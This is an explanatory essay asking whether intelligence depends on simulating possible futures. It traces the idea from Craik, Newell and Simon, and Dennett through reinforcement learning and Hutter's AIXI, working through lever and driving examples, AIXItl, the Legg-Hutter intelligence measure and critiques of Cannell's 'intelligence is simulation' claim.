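# Does intelligence depend on simulating possible futures? AIXI, planning with a model, and learning without one

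## What does it mean to say that intelligence is simulating futures?

A long-standing view in psychology and artificial intelligence holds that intelligence consists of simulating possible futures. An intelligent being predicts what would follow from each of several actions and takes the action with the best predicted result. The AI writer Jacob Cannell has described simulation as the core of intelligence, and supporters often cite AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent that Marcus Hutter defined through an exhaustive search over futures. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued instead that a machine can act well by responding directly to the world, without an internal model of it. Part of the disagreement is about wording, because some people who equate intelligence with simulation mean that nothing else could be intelligent, while others mean only that looking ahead helps. It is easy to mistake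 evidence that looking ahead helps for evidence that intelligence requires it.

### One decision, made two ways

A woman drives to work every morning. The bridge takes her 20 minutes and the ring road takes 30. She has turned towards the bridge several hundred times and no longer thinks about it. One morning the radio reports that a lane on the bridge has closed. She pictures the bridge and guesses there is an even chance of a queue that would add half an hour. Then she pictures the ring road, expects no delay there, and takes it.

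Reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies how to learn behaviour from reward, has a name for each part of this story. The driver is the agent, and the roads, the other cars and the radio make up the environment. The two take turns: the agent sends an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, which is a number that measures how well things are going. Here the reward can be minus the number of minutes she spends in the car. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, for every history of past actions and observations. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, writes it as π(a | h, g), the probability of action a given the history h and the task g. The value of a history under a policy is the total reward that the agent can expect from that point on:

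V(h) = E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T | h, π]

The horizon, T, is the number of steps ahead for which rewards count. A Q-value is the expected total reward within that horizon for a given first action. On the morning of the closure, the driver's Q-value is 0.5 × (−20) + 0.5 × (−50) = −35 for the bridge and −30 for the ring road, so the ring road is the better choice.

She needed a world model to get these numbers. A world model is anything that predicts what the environment will do next, given the history and an action. Hers includes the fact that lane closures cause queues. Simulation means running a world model forward to produce a possible future without acting in the world, and each run is called a rollout. Search, or planning, means comparing the simulated results of several courses of action to choose one.

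On ordinary mornings she does none of this. Habits of her kind can come from model-free learning, in which an agent learns a policy or values directly from experience, without an explicit world model. A common rule moves the stored value a small part of the way towards each new result:

new Q = old Q + α × (result − old Q)

Suppose that α is 0.1 and that the stored values are −20 for the bridge and −30 for the ring road. One morning in a 50-minute queue lowers the bridge's value from −20 to −23, so she would still choose the bridge by habit. She would have to sit through four such queues before its value fell to about −30.3, just below the ring road's, whereas imagining the queue changed her choice before she had sat in one.

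The term "world model" has no settled meaning. Zhu notes that researchers apply it to video generators, learned simulators and systems that predict observations and actions together, and that one can even view a policy as containing an implicit model. Zhu defines it broadly, as any learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that supports understanding, prediction or decisions. The driver's habit might qualify under this definition, since it reflects the fact that the bridge is usually quick. Whether an agent has a model remains an open question under the narrower definition, which requires predictions of what happens after a given action.

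An agent can also use a model at different times. Zhu distinguishes planning at the moment of choice, using simulated experience to improve a policy, and acting directly from a learned policy. The first is called decision-time planning, and the second is called background planning. The driver does background planning if she goes over the routes in her head on Sunday night, changes her habit, and then drives on Monday without thinking about which route to take.

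### Where the idea comes from

The classic early statement comes from the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik, whose *The Nature of Explanation* (1943) divided reasoning into three steps. A person translates an external process into words, numbers or other symbols, reasons from those symbols to others, and translates the result back into the world, for instance by building a bridge to the design. Machines can go through the same steps. Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a set of pulleys on levers, adds oscillations of several frequencies, and the sum rises and falls as the water does at a given place. Craik considered the device a model of the tide, though it looks nothing like one, because it works in the same way in the respects that matter for the prediction.

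Craik thought models were useful because trying something out on a model is cheaper or easier than trying it in reality. Engineers tested a small model of the liner *Queen Mary* in a tank because this was cheaper than testing at sea, and a designer can try out bridges in thought without sending a train over each one. Craik wrote that if an organism carries a "small-scale model" of reality and of its own possible actions in its head, it can try out alternatives, pick the best, and react to situations before they arise. This leaves open whether a creature could act well without a model. Craik also proposed that thought itself models, or parallels, reality, but he offered this as a hypothesis and allowed that a mind may also work in other ways.

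Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of artificial intelligence, proposed the heuristic search hypothesis in 1976. It holds that computers and people solve problems by generating symbol structures and modifying them step by step until one passes a test for being a solution. The search grows exponentially with depth. If every step offers B options, a tree of depth D has B^D endpoints, so 30 options at each of four steps make 810,000. Newell and Simon therefore did not equate intelligence with the amount of search. Chess programs of the day sometimes grew trees of a million branches or more, while grandmasters seldom explored more than a hundred because they recognised which moves deserved attention. On this account, a system that knows enough goes straight to its goal and risks a large search only where its knowledge runs out.

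In *The Role of Language in Intelligence*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1994) placed inner trial and error in an evolutionary setting by classifying creatures by how they test their behaviour. Darwinian creatures have fixed behaviour, and natural selection keeps the ones whose behaviour works. Skinnerian creatures, named after the behaviourist B. F. Skinner, try out actions in the world and repeat those that bring reward. Popperian creatures, named after the philosopher Karl Popper, use inner trial and error to reject the worst options before risking them. Dennett placed Gregorian creatures, named after the psychologist Richard Gregory, above these three. They use tools that others have designed, especially words.

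A Popperian creature needs an inner source of feedback, and Dennett argued that this "inner environment" must contain a lot of information about the outer one. He warned against picturing it as a replica of the world, in which a little hot stove in the head would burn a little finger. In *Kinds of Minds*, he compared a flight simulator, which lets pilots practise for a crisis in safety, with a book that describes every contingency. He called the book "equally Popperian", if perhaps less effective. He also counted bodily reactions among the filters. A rat that has vomited after eating a new food will avoid anything that looks and smells like it.

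These examples stretch the category a long way, because neither requires simulation. The pilot may have taken one rule from the book for each emergency, and the rat may only attach a bad value to a smell. Godfrey-Smith (2018), in *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution*, therefore objects that Dennett sometimes requires too little. If filtering behaviour by past experience were enough, classical conditioning would qualify, as when Pavlov's dogs learned to expect food after a bell. Testing options offline requires an internal process that assesses the consequences of each one. Godfrey-Smith thinks only people clearly have this, though some mammals and birds may too. Dennett (2018), in *Comment to Clatterbuck*, conceded part of the point in reply to another philosopher. He called his creatures deliberate caricatures, described cases between blind trial and offline testing, and classed the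 rat's aversion as a simple substitute for a model that involves more comprehension. Creatures can thus rule out bad actions in advance without simulating them, so good first moves alone are weak evidence of simulation.

In agent foundations, the theoretical study of what agents are, simulation can be part of the definition of agency. Agency means deliberately choosing actions that will achieve a goal, which requires at least a goal inside the system, a world model, and a mechanism that runs the model repeatedly while the system searches for actions. This definition doesn't establish that competent systems have these parts, and it leaves open which environments would push evolution or machine training to produce them.

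One answer starts with an agent that can store only a limited number of situations, along with a good action for each. In a new situation, the agent finds the most similar stored ones and blends their actions. This works if similar situations call for similar actions and the memory holds something close enough. In a sufficiently varied world, almost every new situation is too far from all the stored ones for blending to work, so the agent does better by working out what state the world is in. The argument depends on the memory limit, since an unlimited memory would have an entry for every situation. It also gives the agent a reason to model the world but not necessarily to simulate futures, as the definition requires, because the agent might calculate an action directly from the model's output without planning.

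### Four claims under one slogan

The slogan can express at least four different claims, and each has its own way of being wrong.

| Claim | What it asserts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Intelligence is simulation | An intelligent agent that simulates nothing, or a simulator with no intelligence |
| Search | An agent must search futures when it acts | An agent that chooses equally well from a stored policy |
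| Model | An agent must contain a world model | An agent, competent at many tasks, whose workings yield no predictions of its environment |
| Usefulness | Search and models help when resources are limited | Comparisons at equal cost in which planning brings no gain |

The claim that intelligence is simulating futures faces two objections. First, Kelvin's tide-predicting machine simulates the tide very well, but nobody considers it intelligent, so a defender has to say which simulations count. The natural answer is to count only simulations used to make a choice. Second, even with that restriction, a single intelligent agent that doesn't simulate futures would refute the claim.

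You can rarely tell from behaviour alone whether an agent searches. Dennett describes a child who copies a weaverbird's nest by following the same series of steps as the bird. The two would look the same on film, but their actions are controlled very differently, because the bird apparently runs evolved, special-purpose routines. Unusual conditions bring out the difference. When a researcher played recordings of running water to beavers, they plastered the loudspeakers with mud. An animal that compared the results of its actions might have noticed that there was no leak to stop. Beavers build excellent dams, but they are poor evidence for the search claim.

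The meaning of the model claim depends on what counts as containing a model. Zhu holds that an agent need not model the world explicitly to learn a policy, but that it often has to capture relevant aspects of its environment implicitly to make effective decisions. If any trace of the environment's regularities in a policy counts as a model, then every competent agent has one and the claim is true by definition. The claim is substantive only if someone can say how to extract predictions from the agent and check them.

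The usefulness claim is the least controversial. The driver's morning is an example of it, but doesn't support the other three claims. A neighbour who has lived through twenty closures might take the ring road whenever the radio mentions the bridge. He would make the same choice as she does, at the same moment, without comparing any futures. His rule links a radio report to a turn of the wheel and need not predict a queue. Her planning was useful because she lacked his experience. Calling planning useful means comparing particular agents with particular limits on time, memory and experience, while calling it necessary is a claim about every possible agent. Fire needs oxygen without being oxygen, and in the same way, even a proof that intelligence needs planning would not show that intelligence is planning.

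The neighbour has only one habit, so his case is not evidence about an agent that has to cope with thousands of unfamiliar tasks, which is where the model claim is most plausible. If the search claim is true, so is the model claim, because simulating futures requires a predictor. But the model claim could be true without the search claim, since an agent may have an excellent model and never use it to compare actions.

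### Simulation without search, and search without simulation

Suppose the driver has already committed to the ring road and wants to tell her office when she will arrive. She runs her world model forward under one fixed policy, staying on that road, to predict her arrival time. This is simulation without search, because she isn't comparing alternatives.

Search can also work without simulating the world. To solve 5X + 3 = 2X + 15, a student subtracts 2X from both sides, then 3, then divides by 3, and arrives at X = 4. Newell and Simon treated this kind of algebra as search because each step produces a new expression and checks it against the form a solution must have, though the search tree has only one branch. Solving the equation doesn't require predicting the future. A programmer who tries candidate programs until one reproduces a given list of numbers is also searching, with many failures,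 without asking what would happen if she acted one way or another.

An agent may also rely on search that was finished before it acts. A chess player who plays a memorized opening that analysts worked out over several months compares no futures at the board. Engineers get a similar effect by distillation, in which they train a policy to reproduce the choices that a slower search would make. Such a policy counts against the claim that an agent must search when it acts, but not against the thesis that every good policy owes its quality to some earlier search. According to Godfrey-Smith, Dennett argues for something close to that thesis, namely that all adaptive improvement rests on a process of generating and testing. But natural selection tests live organisms in the real world, so even if Dennett is right that every adaptation comes from trial and error, only some of that trial and error takes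 place in simulation.

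## How does AIXI choose an action?

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an agent that starts out knowing nothing about its environment and always takes the action with the highest expected total reward. Hutter's *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000) built it from two older theories. Decision theory gives the best action for an agent that knows the probability of each response from its environment. Algorithmic information theory gives a universal method of prediction for when those probabilities are unknown. Hutter kept the formula from decision theory but replaced the unknown probabilities with the universal predictions. AIXI therefore has a learning part that predicts the environment's responses and a planning part that uses those predictions to choose an action.

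With enough computing power, a program could play perfect chess by checking every line of play. But Hutter argued in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003) that even unlimited computing power alone would not solve driving a car or surviving in the wild, because it is hard even to state precisely what the problem is. He offered AIXI as a precise statement of the problem.

### Learning with every program at once

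The agent acts for m steps. At step k, it sends an action aₖ and receives a percept consisting of an observation oₖ and a reward rₖ. AIXI assumes that some computer program turns the actions into the percepts, and it considers all such programs. U is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, and U(q, a₁…aₘ) stands for the percepts that program q outputs when given actions a₁ to aₘ. A program is consistent with the history if, given the agent's past actions, it outputs exactly the percepts the agent received.

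Many programs will usually be consistent, and they will disagree about what comes next. AIXI gives program q the weight 2^(−ℓ(q)), where ℓ(q) is its length in bits, so each additional bit halves the weight. The idea comes from Ray Solomonoff, who worked out in the 1960s how to predict a sequence from an unknown source. Solomonoff's prior gives a string x this probability:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over all programs p whose output begins with x

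Choosing each bit of a program by tossing a fair coin produces any particular ℓ-bit program with probability 2^(−ℓ). M(x) is therefore the probability that a program produced this way prints output that begins with x.

The sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 shows how the weights work. Most people expect 10 next, because the rule 2k fits. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter point out in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) that the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next. Solomonoff's prior gives weight to both hypotheses, but much less to the longer formula because it takes more bits to write down. If the next number were 58, that would rule out 2k and increase the longer formula's share of the total weight.

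Solomonoff also proved that this method learns. Let μ be the true probabilities behind the sequence, and let K(μ) be the length in bits of the shortest program that computes them. The error at each step is the gap between the predicted and true probability of the next bit. Over an endless sequence, the expected sum of the squared errors is at most ½ ln 2 × K(μ), plus a constant. If K(μ) is 1,000 bits, this limit is about 347 plus the constant. Because the sum is finite over infinitely many steps, the errors must shrink towards zero.

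Solomonoff's theory covers a predictor that observes but doesn't act. Hutter extended it to an agent by letting the programs read the agent's actions as well as print percepts. The programs are deterministic, but a weighted mixture of them can represent chance. For a fair coin toss, half of the weight belongs to programs that print heads and half to programs that print tails.

### Planning to the last step

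Once the mixture supplies probabilities, AIXI chooses by expectimax, a procedure that alternates between taking a maximum over actions and an average over percepts. Write h for the history, a for an action, e for the percept that follows it and r for the reward in that percept. The value of a history under the best possible choices is then:

V(h) = max(a) Σ(e) P(e | h, a) × [r + V(h, a, e)]

The parentheses after max and Σ show what each ranges over. The value of a finished life is zero, so the calculation starts at the last step and works back to the present. Written out in full, with the program weights in place of P, this becomes the AIXI equation, which Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives in one line:

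aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] × Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q))

The last sum runs over every program q for which U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ. This condition covers both the real past and one imagined future, so the sum excludes any program that doesn't reproduce the past. The sum is the weight of that future. The square brackets contain the total reward the agent would collect in it, from now until step m. To their left, Σ(oₘrₘ) averages over the last percept and max(aₘ) picks the best last action, and these two steps repeat back to the present. The "arg" means that the result is the best action rather than its value. The weights don't add up to 1, but dividing them all by the same number wouldn't change which action is best.

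The maxima and sums have to alternate because the agent sees each percept before it chooses its next action. Hutter also gave an equivalent definition without the alternation, in which AIXI compares whole policies. For each policy that agrees with its past actions, AIXI adds up the future rewards under every program q that agrees with the past percepts, weighting each program's rewards by 2^(−ℓ(q)). It then takes the next action of the policy with the highest total.

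### Two levers

Suppose an agent can pull a left lever, L, or a right lever, R, and only two programs, Dud and Jackpot, are consistent with what it has seen. L gives a reward of 0.5 under both programs. R gives 0 under Dud and 1 under Jackpot. Dud is 3 bits long and Jackpot is 5, which is far too short for real programs but keeps the arithmetic simple. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, which become 0.8 and 0.2 when divided by their sum.

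If the agent always pulls L, it collects 0.5m over m steps. It learns nothing on the way, because L pays the same in either case. A single pull of R settles the question. With probability 0.8 it pays nothing, so only Dud is still consistent, and the agent does best to pull L for the remaining m − 1 steps. With probability 0.2 it pays 1, and the agent keeps pulling R to the end. The expected total is:

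0.8 × 0.5(m − 1) + 0.2 × m = 0.6m − 0.4

| Steps left (m) | Always L | R first, then adapt | AIXI's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | L |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | L |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.4 | L |
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.0 | either |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.6 | R |
| 10 | 5.0 | 5.6 | R |

With three steps left AIXI stays with L, and with five it tries R, although R will probably give no reward. It needs no separate rule telling it to be curious. An agent that already knew which program was running would expect a total reward of 0.6m over the remaining m steps. AIXI expects 0.4 less if it tries R, because there is an 80% chance that it loses 0.5 once. Knowing which program is running adds 0.1 per step on average, which exceeds that expected loss only if more than four steps remain. Waiting doesn't help, since each pull of L before the test leaves one fewer step in which to use the result.

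The test is worthwhile only because the maxima and sums alternate, which lets the agent choose its second action after seeing the result of the first. If the agent had to fix all five actions in advance, pulling R once and then L four times would bring 0.2 + 2.0 = 2.2, which is less than the 2.5 from L alone, so it would never try R.

Researchers in reinforcement learning often give their agents a bonus for visiting new situations, to stop them from settling too early on what they know. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report on how AI might develop beyond the human level, notes that AIXI needs no such bonus. AIXI explores when the information is likely to raise later reward, and stops when it is certain enough. It would ignore a third lever that produced endlessly varied flashing lights but no reward.

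The result depends heavily on the program lengths. If Jackpot were 4 bits long instead of 5, the weights would be 2/3 and 1/3, trying R first would bring (2/3)m − 1/3, and AIXI would test the lever whenever more than two steps remained. The lengths depend on the choice of U, because a program that is short in one language can be longer in another. Any universal machine can imitate any other using a fixed interpreter, so the difference never exceeds the length of that interpreter, and Legg and Hutter expect it to be small for reasonable machines. Even so, a difference of one bit changed the decision at three and four steps here, and *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) describes the choice of machine as "highly nontrivial".

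### The cost of choosing this way

The tree for the levers is small because one pull of R removes all doubt. In general, the number of futures grows exponentially with the number of steps, as in Newell and Simon's search trees. With two actions and two possible percepts at each step, there are 4^m futures over m steps, or about a million at m = 10 and about 1.1 trillion at m = 20. For a machine with something like a video camera for input, Hutter suggested 2^65,536 possible combinations of action and percept at each step and a life of about four billion steps. The number of futures would then have roughly 85 trillion digits.

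This tree is still finite because there are finitely many actions, percepts and steps. If the probabilities are known and computable, a computer could in principle work through it. Hutter gave the example of the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route through a set of cities. An agent that knows all the distances can name the shortest route straight away, because the formula already includes a complete search of the routes. Hutter called this "solution" unacceptable in terms of performance.

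The mixture is a harder obstacle, because no computer can calculate it exactly even with unlimited time. To find the weight of a future, you need to know which programs produce it. You can run all programs side by side and add the weight of each one when it prints the right percepts, and this total rises towards the true value. But some programs run forever without printing anything more, and no general method can distinguish them from programs that are merely slow, so you never learn how much weight is missing. Suppose a 3-bit program has reproduced the history and a 2-bit program is still running without printing anything more. If the 2-bit program ever prints the right percepts, it will have twice the weight of the 3-bit program, and it may predict the opposite.

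Hutter therefore described AIXI as computable in the limit, meaning that an algorithm could keep revising its answer and eventually settle on the right action, though nobody could tell when it had done so. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that this does not hold for an agent with an infinite horizon under Hutter's original definition of value. One reason is that actions can tie. At m = 4 both levers are worth exactly 2.0, so either would do, but an algorithm that has only approximate values may keep switching between them forever. The original definition also counts only futures in which the percepts never stop, which adds another level of incomputability. Leike and Hutter recovered computability in the limit by changing the definition of value and letting the agent accept any action within a small margin of the best. Hutter's own answer to the problem was AIXItl,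 a version with limits on computing time and program length, and later researchers built programs that approximate AIXI by random sampling.

### A measure that AIXI maximises by construction

Legg and Hutter started from an informal definition, on which intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They turned it into a formula for the score of a policy π:

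Υ(π) = Σ(μ) 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π)

Here μ ranges over all computable environments in which the total reward can't exceed 1, and V(μ, π) is π's expected total reward in μ. K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, the length of the shortest program that describes it. Simpler environments therefore count for more. Because K can't be computed in general, neither can an agent's exact score.

Some comparisons are still possible. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, would score very low because it can only play chess, which is a single, fairly complex environment. Legg and Hutter rank it below a program that keeps a table of which action has earned the most reward after each observation and tries a random action one time in ten. That program scores higher because it learns simple regularities in a great many environments.

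Looking further ahead raises the score in some environments. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, an agent stands at the bottom of a playground slide. Resting gives a reward of 1/32 on the first step and 1/64 on the second. Climbing gives no reward, but sliding down on the second step gives 1/4. An agent that cares only about the next reward never climbs. A learned habit of climbing would get the same score as planning ahead, although Legg and Hutter say that the agent must plan. The formula counts only the reward and, as they point out, places no limits on how the agent works inside.

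The score also rewards good bets, whether or not they succeed. Legg and Hutter imagine a questioner who lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each. You get the note every time you say yes, so after twelve rounds the intelligent answer is yes. Unknown to you, the questioner will shoot anyone who says yes in the thirteenth round. A less intelligent person who hadn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive. Similarly, AIXI with three steps left pulls L and earns 1.5, even if the program is Jackpot and R would have earned 3.

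AIXI gets the top score on a Legg-Hutter test that uses the same environments and weights as AIXI's prior. The reward that a policy can expect from a mixture of environments is the weighted average of what it can expect from each one. With five steps left, always pulling L has an expected reward of 0.8 × 2.5 + 0.2 × 2.5 = 2.5, and trying R first has an expected reward of 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 5 = 2.6. These sums are AIXI's estimates for the two policies, and they would also be the policies' Legg-Hutter scores if Dud and Jackpot were the only environments in the test and had those weights. AIXI picks the policy with the highest estimate, which is then also the policy with the highest score, so *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) says that AIXI comes first "per definition".

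This argument holds for any weighting of the environments. *Universal Agent Mixtures* describes a family of intelligence measures, one for each weighting. An agent that plans with a measure's weights gets the highest possible score on that measure. Such an agent is Bayes-optimal, which means it achieves the highest expected reward averaged over all the environments it considers possible, weighted by its prior belief in each. AIXI is the Bayes-optimal agent for Solomonoff's kind of prior.

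### Where planning sits in AIXI

In 2000, Hutter wrote cautiously that when the horizon is longer than one step, the alternating maxima and averages "can be interpreted as abstract planning". He made the remark in a survey of artificial intelligence methods, where he separated those that AIXI's definition includes from those that might emerge from it. He counted reinforcement learning and decision theory as included, and wrote that logical reasoning about the world would at best emerge.

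Hutter used stronger language in 2012, writing that the equation incorporates planning directly and that AIXI, considered as an algorithm, plans by a deep expectimax search that ends only with its death. In the same article, however, he called AIXI more a theory or formal definition than an algorithm. The two statements are compatible because the equation defines the best action and describes one procedure for finding it, but that procedure needs exact values of the mixture, which no machine can compute.

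In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein and colleagues, including Hutter and Legg, place AIXI at the top of a scale of intelligence, above human-level AI and superintelligence, and treat it as an upper limit that computable systems can approach. They describe AIXI's mixture of environments, updated after every percept, as a "world model" that it uses for planning. One basic problem they list is that AIXI is incomputable. Another is that it considers only computable environments, so it can't represent itself, or a second AIXI, as part of the world.

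They also warn against unequal comparisons. AIXI is a learning method, so a fair comparison sets it against a neural network together with its training procedure, or sets a trained network against an AIXI that has received the same data. A specialised system may still beat AIXI on a particular set of tests, because AIXI's advantage is guaranteed only as the range of tasks grows towards all computable ones.

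Genewein and colleagues are more reserved about the value of search than the AIXI equation might suggest. They reject the argument that, if search is central to intelligence, more computing power means more search and so more intelligence. In their report, they say that giving brute-force search more power fails in almost every domain beyond toy problems, including chess. Progress has come from searching less, using better prior assumptions, rules of thumb, and learned estimates of value that cut a line of play short. They also cite recent theoretical work in which the predictor could in principle do most of AIXI's work. The AIXI recipe would suggest training a very broad predictor and adding explicit planning on top, but they consider it an open question how far models trained by reinforcement learning already make such decisions implicitly.

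## Does AIXI show that simulation is the core of intelligence?

Jacob Cannell argued in 2010 that AIXI shows simulation is the core of intelligence. He reasoned that AIXI is the most intelligent agent possible and has to simulate the universe in great detail. Real agents never reach AIXI, but he argued that they get closer to it as they become more intelligent, so they simulate the universe in more and more detail. He concluded that "intelligence is simulation" and used this to argue that people today almost certainly live in a simulation, because advanced civilisations would run so many of them.

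AIXI gives this argument some support. Its formula weighs every program that reproduces the agent's past, and the obvious way to find out what a program predicts is to run it. But the programs only have to reproduce what the agent observes, so how much of the universe they simulate depends on those observations. Dud and Jackpot, the two programs in the lever example, print a reward for each pull and contain nothing about the room or the machinery behind the levers. A program that reproduces years of video may well include some physics, because that could make it shorter.

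### Knowing what a program does without running it

In a comment on Cannell's essay, rhollerith doubted that a superintelligence would run many simulations. Engineers run programs and simulate microchips, rhollerith argued, because people find it hard to work out on paper what a design will do, and a superintelligence would almost certainly have better ways to find out. To illustrate this, rhollerith wrote a short program that adds up a list of numbers and offered $10 to anyone who could find an input that broke it. Another commenter suggested a circular list, whose end leads back to its beginning, so the addition never finishes. As rhollerith pointed out, neither of them had needed to run the program to write it or to find the flaw.

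Cannell replied that no single method can take any program and any input and predict the output faster than the program produces it. rhollerith agreed, but thought that agents would rarely need a complete prediction. For example, it may be enough to know that a chess program follows the rules and wins. Cannell answered that with a perfect simulation of someone's chess program, he would need only a few more lines of code to build a better one.

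Both have a point. A program that adds the numbers from 1 to a million one at a time needs about a million steps, while the formula n(n + 1)/2 gives 500,000,500,000 almost at once. Cannell's principle rules out a shortcut that works for every program, but it allows shortcuts for particular programs, and designers tend to choose programs they can understand. Where nobody knows a shortcut, as with the airflow around a new aircraft, simulation may be the best method. This shows that simulation is useful, but Cannell's claim is stronger than that.

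### The best action and how to find it

The AIXI equation defines the best action by describing a search, but an agent can take the same action without doing the search. When only Dud and Jackpot are possible, this rule is enough:

- If you have never tried R and more than four steps remain, pull R.
- If R has paid, keep pulling it.
- Otherwise, pull L.

In every situation, an agent with this rule makes a choice that AIXI would accept, without comparing futures when it acts. Someone may have worked out the rule by searching futures beforehand, or the agent may have learned it by trial and error over many rounds with similar levers.

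The Legg-Hutter measure doesn't distinguish these agents because it counts only the rewards they earn. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that a lookup table can score arbitrarily close to AIXI, using a version of the measure in which later rewards can count for less. If each reward counts for 10 percent less than the one before, the rewards after step 44 make up less than 1 percent of the total. A table of AIXI's actions for the first 44 steps would therefore score within 0.01 of AIXI on a scale from 0 to 1, whatever it did afterwards. With two possible percepts at each step, the table would need about 17.6 trillion entries. No general algorithm could fill it in, because AIXI is incomputable, but the table would earn its score without simulating anything.

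Cannell could deny that the table is intelligent. Bennett (2023) gives a reason to do so in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, arguing that what matters is how efficiently an agent learns, because even a lookup table can predict perfectly with enough examples. But if a high score on the Legg-Hutter measure doesn't make the table intelligent, AIXI's top score can't by itself show that AIXI's method is the core of intelligence.

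### What agents with limited time approach

The second step of Cannell's argument assumes that an agent gets closer to AIXI by doing more of what the equation describes. Hutter considered such an agent, which limits the length and running time of the programs in the mixture and then searches every future up to its horizon. He called it practically useless, even leaving aside the computation the mixture requires, because a chess player that relies on brute-force search plays very badly in any reasonable time. With 30 options at each move, a thousand times more computing power lets such a player look only about two moves further ahead. A different method could come much closer to AIXI's choices with the same resources.

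Hutter's other design, AIXItl, has a limit of t on computing time per step and a limit of l on program length in bits. Running every short program in the hope that one of them does something clever is an old idea, which Hutter compared to monkeys at typewriters. The difficulty is to recognise the clever one. In AIXItl, each program proposes an action and also claims a total future reward. To stop programs from winning by exaggeration, Hutter admits only those that come with a proof that they never claim more than AIXI's own mixture would expect them to earn. AIXItl then works as follows:

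1. It generates every string of a fixed length and keeps those that prove that some program never exaggerates.
2. It discards any of these programs that are longer than l bits.
3. It gives each remaining program the history so far and lets it run for time t. A program that hasn't answered by then gets a claim of zero.
4. It takes the action proposed by the program with the highest claim.
5. It receives the next percept, adds it to the history and returns to step 3.

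Suppose that five steps remain in the lever example and that AIXItl considers three programs:

| Program | Expected reward | Claim | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always pull L | 2.5 | 2.5 | Admitted |
| Try R first, then adapt | 2.6 | 2.6 | Admitted, and AIXItl follows it |
| Always pull R | 1.0 | 5.0 | Rejected, because the claim is false |

If the second program could only justify a claim of 2.4, AIXItl would follow the first program and pull L. Hutter proved that AIXItl's claims are at least as high as those of any admissible program within its limits, but he acknowledged that a program that acts well and can't prove it may lose to a worse one. The method is also extremely slow, because it runs up to 2^l programs for each action. If l is 100 bits, about 12 characters of text, a computer running a billion billion programs per second would need about 40,000 years to choose one action. Checking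 all the possible proofs beforehand would normally take even longer.

AIXItl searches over programs and doesn't itself compare sequences of future actions and percepts. A program that searches futures might have the highest claim, but the three-line lever rule could match it if someone added a claim and a proof to the rule. Hutter also noted that the proofs can establish how much reward to expect without running the slow programs that dominate AIXI's mixture. A proof then replaces a simulation, which supports rhollerith's side of the argument.

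AIXItl still depends on prediction, because each claim is a forecast of future reward. Hutter compared the procedure to a person who estimates the consequences of several reactions and picks the best. He doubted that a policy beyond a certain complexity could produce good actions without some process of justifying them. This suggests that capable agents evaluate their options, but they could do so with stored values or proofs instead of simulations.

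Computable versions of AIXI can still search possible futures. *Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl* (Katayama, 2019) keeps AIXI's alternating maxima and averages and sets no limit on program length. It avoids infinite loops by using programming languages in which every program finishes, and avoids exact ties by adding tiny random amounts to the weights. Some computable versions of AIXI therefore search futures and others search programs, and AIXI itself doesn't determine which kind a real agent should resemble.

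### How good is AIXI?

Cannell's argument also relies on AIXI being the most intelligent agent possible. Hutter proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. But Leike and Hutter showed that every policy is Pareto optimal, including one that does nothing. If two policies act differently at some point, there is a computable environment that leads both to that point, and from then on gives the maximum reward for the first policy's action and zero for any other. The second policy does worse in that environment, so it can't do at least as well as the first in every environment.

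AIXI's top score on the Legg-Hutter measure depends on using the same universal machine, and so the same prior beliefs, for the agent and the test. Leike and Hutter constructed a "dogmatic prior" that puts about 99 percent of the agent's belief in an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows a certain policy, but gives zero reward forever once the agent deviates. While the agent follows the policy, it never finds evidence against this belief, because a normal environment would look the same. On a scale from 0 to 1, it expects a reward of at most about 0.01 from deviating, so it follows the policy whenever it expects more than that from doing so.

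Suppose the task is to predict a sequence of bits, with a reward of 1 for each correct prediction. If the policy gets only every third bit right, an AIXI with this dogmatic prior would follow it and average 1/3 per bit, while tossing a coin would average 1/2. This AIXI searches futures as thoroughly as any other. That is strong evidence against equating intelligence with simulation, because an exhaustive search can lead to bad choices if the beliefs behind it are bad. A pure predictor recovers from a poor choice of machine because it keeps receiving data whatever it believes, but an agent learns mainly about the actions it takes, so it may never discover that it was wrong about the others.

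Other priors cause other problems. With an indifference prior, all actions look equally good throughout a finite lifetime, so AIXI's behaviour depends only on how it breaks ties. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a "Gödel prior" that stops AIXItl from acting at all. Leike and Hutter regard the machines that define the indifference and dogmatic priors as unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. One could require a short interpreter between the chosen machine and a reference machine, but would then have to choose the reference machine.

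Bennett thinks the choice of machine is part of a more basic problem, the separation of software from hardware. He calls this computational dualism, comparing it to Descartes' separation of mind from body. What a program does depends on the interpreter that runs it, so he argues that claims about the intelligence of the program alone have no objective meaning. He instead treats the agent as part of its environment and has it look for the least specific rule that fits the examples it has seen. He argues that no other criterion lets an agent learn from fewer examples if all tasks are equally likely. But treating all tasks as equally likely is also an assumption about which tasks matter, and his account describes inputs and outputs without requiring any simulation in between.

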